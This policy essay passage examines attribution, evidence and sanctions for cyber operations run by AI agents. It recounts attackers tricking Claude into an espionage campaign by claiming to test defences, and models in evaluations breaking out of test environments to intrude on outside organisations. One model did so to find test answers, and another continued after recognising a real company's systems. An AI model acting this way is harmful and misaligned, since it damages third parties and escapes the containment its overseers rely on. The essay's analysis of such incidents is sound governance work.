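If AI agents carry out most of a cyber operation, there are fewer people to watch and fewer messages to intercept. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents. It is much harder to tell who is responsible when so few people act through so many accounts. But agents work from written instructions and often write out their reasoning, so a spy who gets into the attackers' machines may find an order that human hackers might only have discussed aloud.

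Ministers then have to decide whether to accuse anyone. An accusation may reveal how an agency got its information, disrupt trade talks or draw attention to the accuser's own hacking. American officials were pressing China over commercial theft in 2013 when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance undermined their position. If an AI agent carried out the attack, ministers also need to know whether anyone ordered it. They may have less time to find out, because the agent can spread while they discuss the evidence.

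A public accusation is stronger when several governments make it together, but the joint accusation over NotPetya took nearly eight months. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations. Governments often publish a conclusion and keep the best evidence secret, which makes it easier for the accused state to dismiss the claim as groundless, as China did in 2013. A developer's logs could be easier to publish than intercepted messages. But they may contain private data, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce, so an independent body would need to check the logs at the company.

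Penalties for a breach come last, if they come at all. Hackers charged in the United States rarely appear in court because they stay in their home countries. Segal and Laskai prefer sanctions on companies that profit from stolen information over further charges, because sanctions can do more harm. AI developers can close an attacker's account faster than any court can act, and without proving which state is behind it. But the attacker can return with a new account or use an open-weight model.

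### What Anthropic could see

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 is the best example so far of a developer's logs serving as evidence. The attackers persuaded Claude that it was testing defences for a security company. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. People chose the roughly 30 targets and approved the most important steps.

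Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September and investigated for about ten days. It closed the accounts, notified the affected organisations, and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

Investigators normally have to infer an attacker's plans from what the victim's computers recorded. Anthropic had the attackers' instructions to Claude and Claude's responses, which no government had until the company shared them.

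Outside experts had several doubts about Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company did not publish the addresses or file hashes that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers, or the evidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. It was unclear how the report measured AI's share of the work, which it put at 80 to 90 per cent, since a thousand routine commands may matter less than one decision about a target. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work, so people still had to check it. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, which gives it an interest in how dangerous AI attacks appear.

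These are good reasons to want an independent check, but weaker ones for thinking the campaign did not happen. The report embarrassed Anthropic because the attackers had used the company's own product to do most of their work.

Investigators get no such logs when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. As these models improve, serious attackers have more reason to switch to them, so this evidence may become rarer while AI attacks become more common. Governments could require companies that host models to keep logs for a fixed period and hand over the relevant parts after an attack. This would reduce honest users' privacy somewhat, and it would not cover attackers who had already switched to running models themselves.

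### When nobody gave the order

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an "autonomous AI agent" had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was, and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. During an internal evaluation, they had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

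The case ended quickly because OpenAI came forward, and Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent. An investigator looking for someone with a motive to attack an AI platform might have wrongly suspected a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations across six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April. Developers run so many tests that even rare failures will happen.

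Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. One model recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued anyway, while the newest model stopped when it realised the same thing. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) was published.

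#### Who is responsible?

The UN norms give victims of such an accident little help, because the norms apply to states, and a government is generally not responsible for a private company's mistake. The norm on the use of a state's territory doesn't help much either, because Anthropic found its three incidents weeks or months after they began. By then the United States could have done little except help investigate.

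The victims can still use national law. Criminal hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if the developer believed its test was sealed off. A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, since a court could ask whether the developer had checked the connection and monitored the test. A foreign victim might have to bring the claim in an American court, and would need the developer's logs as evidence.

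Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside testing company was also involved. This is a sensible way to prevent more accidents, but it is not the same as accepting legal liability. Anthropic was also discussing a review by METR, an independent testing organisation, which would have access to all the transcripts. An outside review matters because the company that owns the logs also has the most to lose from them.

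The law is stricter when a government agency runs the AI agent. A state is responsible for its agencies' conduct even when officials exceed their instructions, and a more lenient rule for their software would be hard to justify. If an agent exceeded its instructions and disabled a hospital, the government running it could owe compensation under international law, even though the norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage.

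### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union can already demand evidence from developers, whether or not a state was behind an incident. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to answer the Commission's requests for information under the AI Act and give access to their models where necessary, as Pisonero Hernández explains in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By 26 August, the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

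In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' intrusions. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office was asking leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. Reports differ on whether the requests to the two companies date from August or October.

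Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

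It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both sets happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, because developers often test a model's hacking ability without the safeguards they add before release, but a narrow one could discourage tests that benefit everyone. The Commission could avoid both problems by letting developers choose their tests while requiring them to contain the models properly.

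### What norms add to blame and sanctions

Supporters of voluntary norms argue that they are useful even without a court or penalties to enforce them. A state that has publicly agreed to spare critical infrastructure can't easily defend an attack on a hospital as normal behaviour. Other states can cite the agreement when they blame that state and impose sanctions, even if the attack did not affect them.

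The 2015 agreement partly supports this claim. China later made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain, and endorsed a G20 statement against commercial theft. When the United States and several allies publicly accused Chinese hackers in December 2018, they could say that China had broken its own commitments. China-US Focus' *The China-US Cyber Spying Deal* (2016) adds that the agreement had made discussions of cyber issues less political, though its effect on hacking was unclear. But China made the original promise under threat of sanctions, so the agreement is poor evidence that a norm works without enforcement.

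A rough comparison of NotPetya and Salt Typhoon suggests that states do not need a norm to justify blame and sanctions. NotPetya caused the kind of damage the norms address, while Salt Typhoon was mostly spying, yet the response to NotPetya was not much stronger. The United States imposed sanctions in both cases. Seven states blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, and in August 2025 agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese companies in a warning about hacking that overlapped with Salt Typhoon.

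The comparison is imperfect, because joint accusations had become more common by 2025 and a technical warning is milder than a formal accusation. Still, governments that have suffered enough harm evidently don't need a norm before they impose penalties. The US bases its sanctions for hacking on its own law, including an order that Obama signed in April 2015, months before the UN's experts finished their list of norms.

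Norms may matter more to countries that were not attacked and want to stay out of disputes between great powers. These countries can more easily condemn a breach of a rule that everyone has endorsed than side with the United States against Russia. The UN can do little beyond condemning a breach, because binding measures would need the Security Council's approval, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

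Segal and Laskai recommend a coalition of states that investigates attacks together and agrees on sanctions. For attacks that use AI, the coalition could arrange in advance to examine developers' logs, so that smaller countries could see evidence for themselves before joining an accusation. Most of the logs would come from American companies, so for countries outside the Western alliances to trust its findings, the coalition would have to investigate attacks on China as well as attacks by China.
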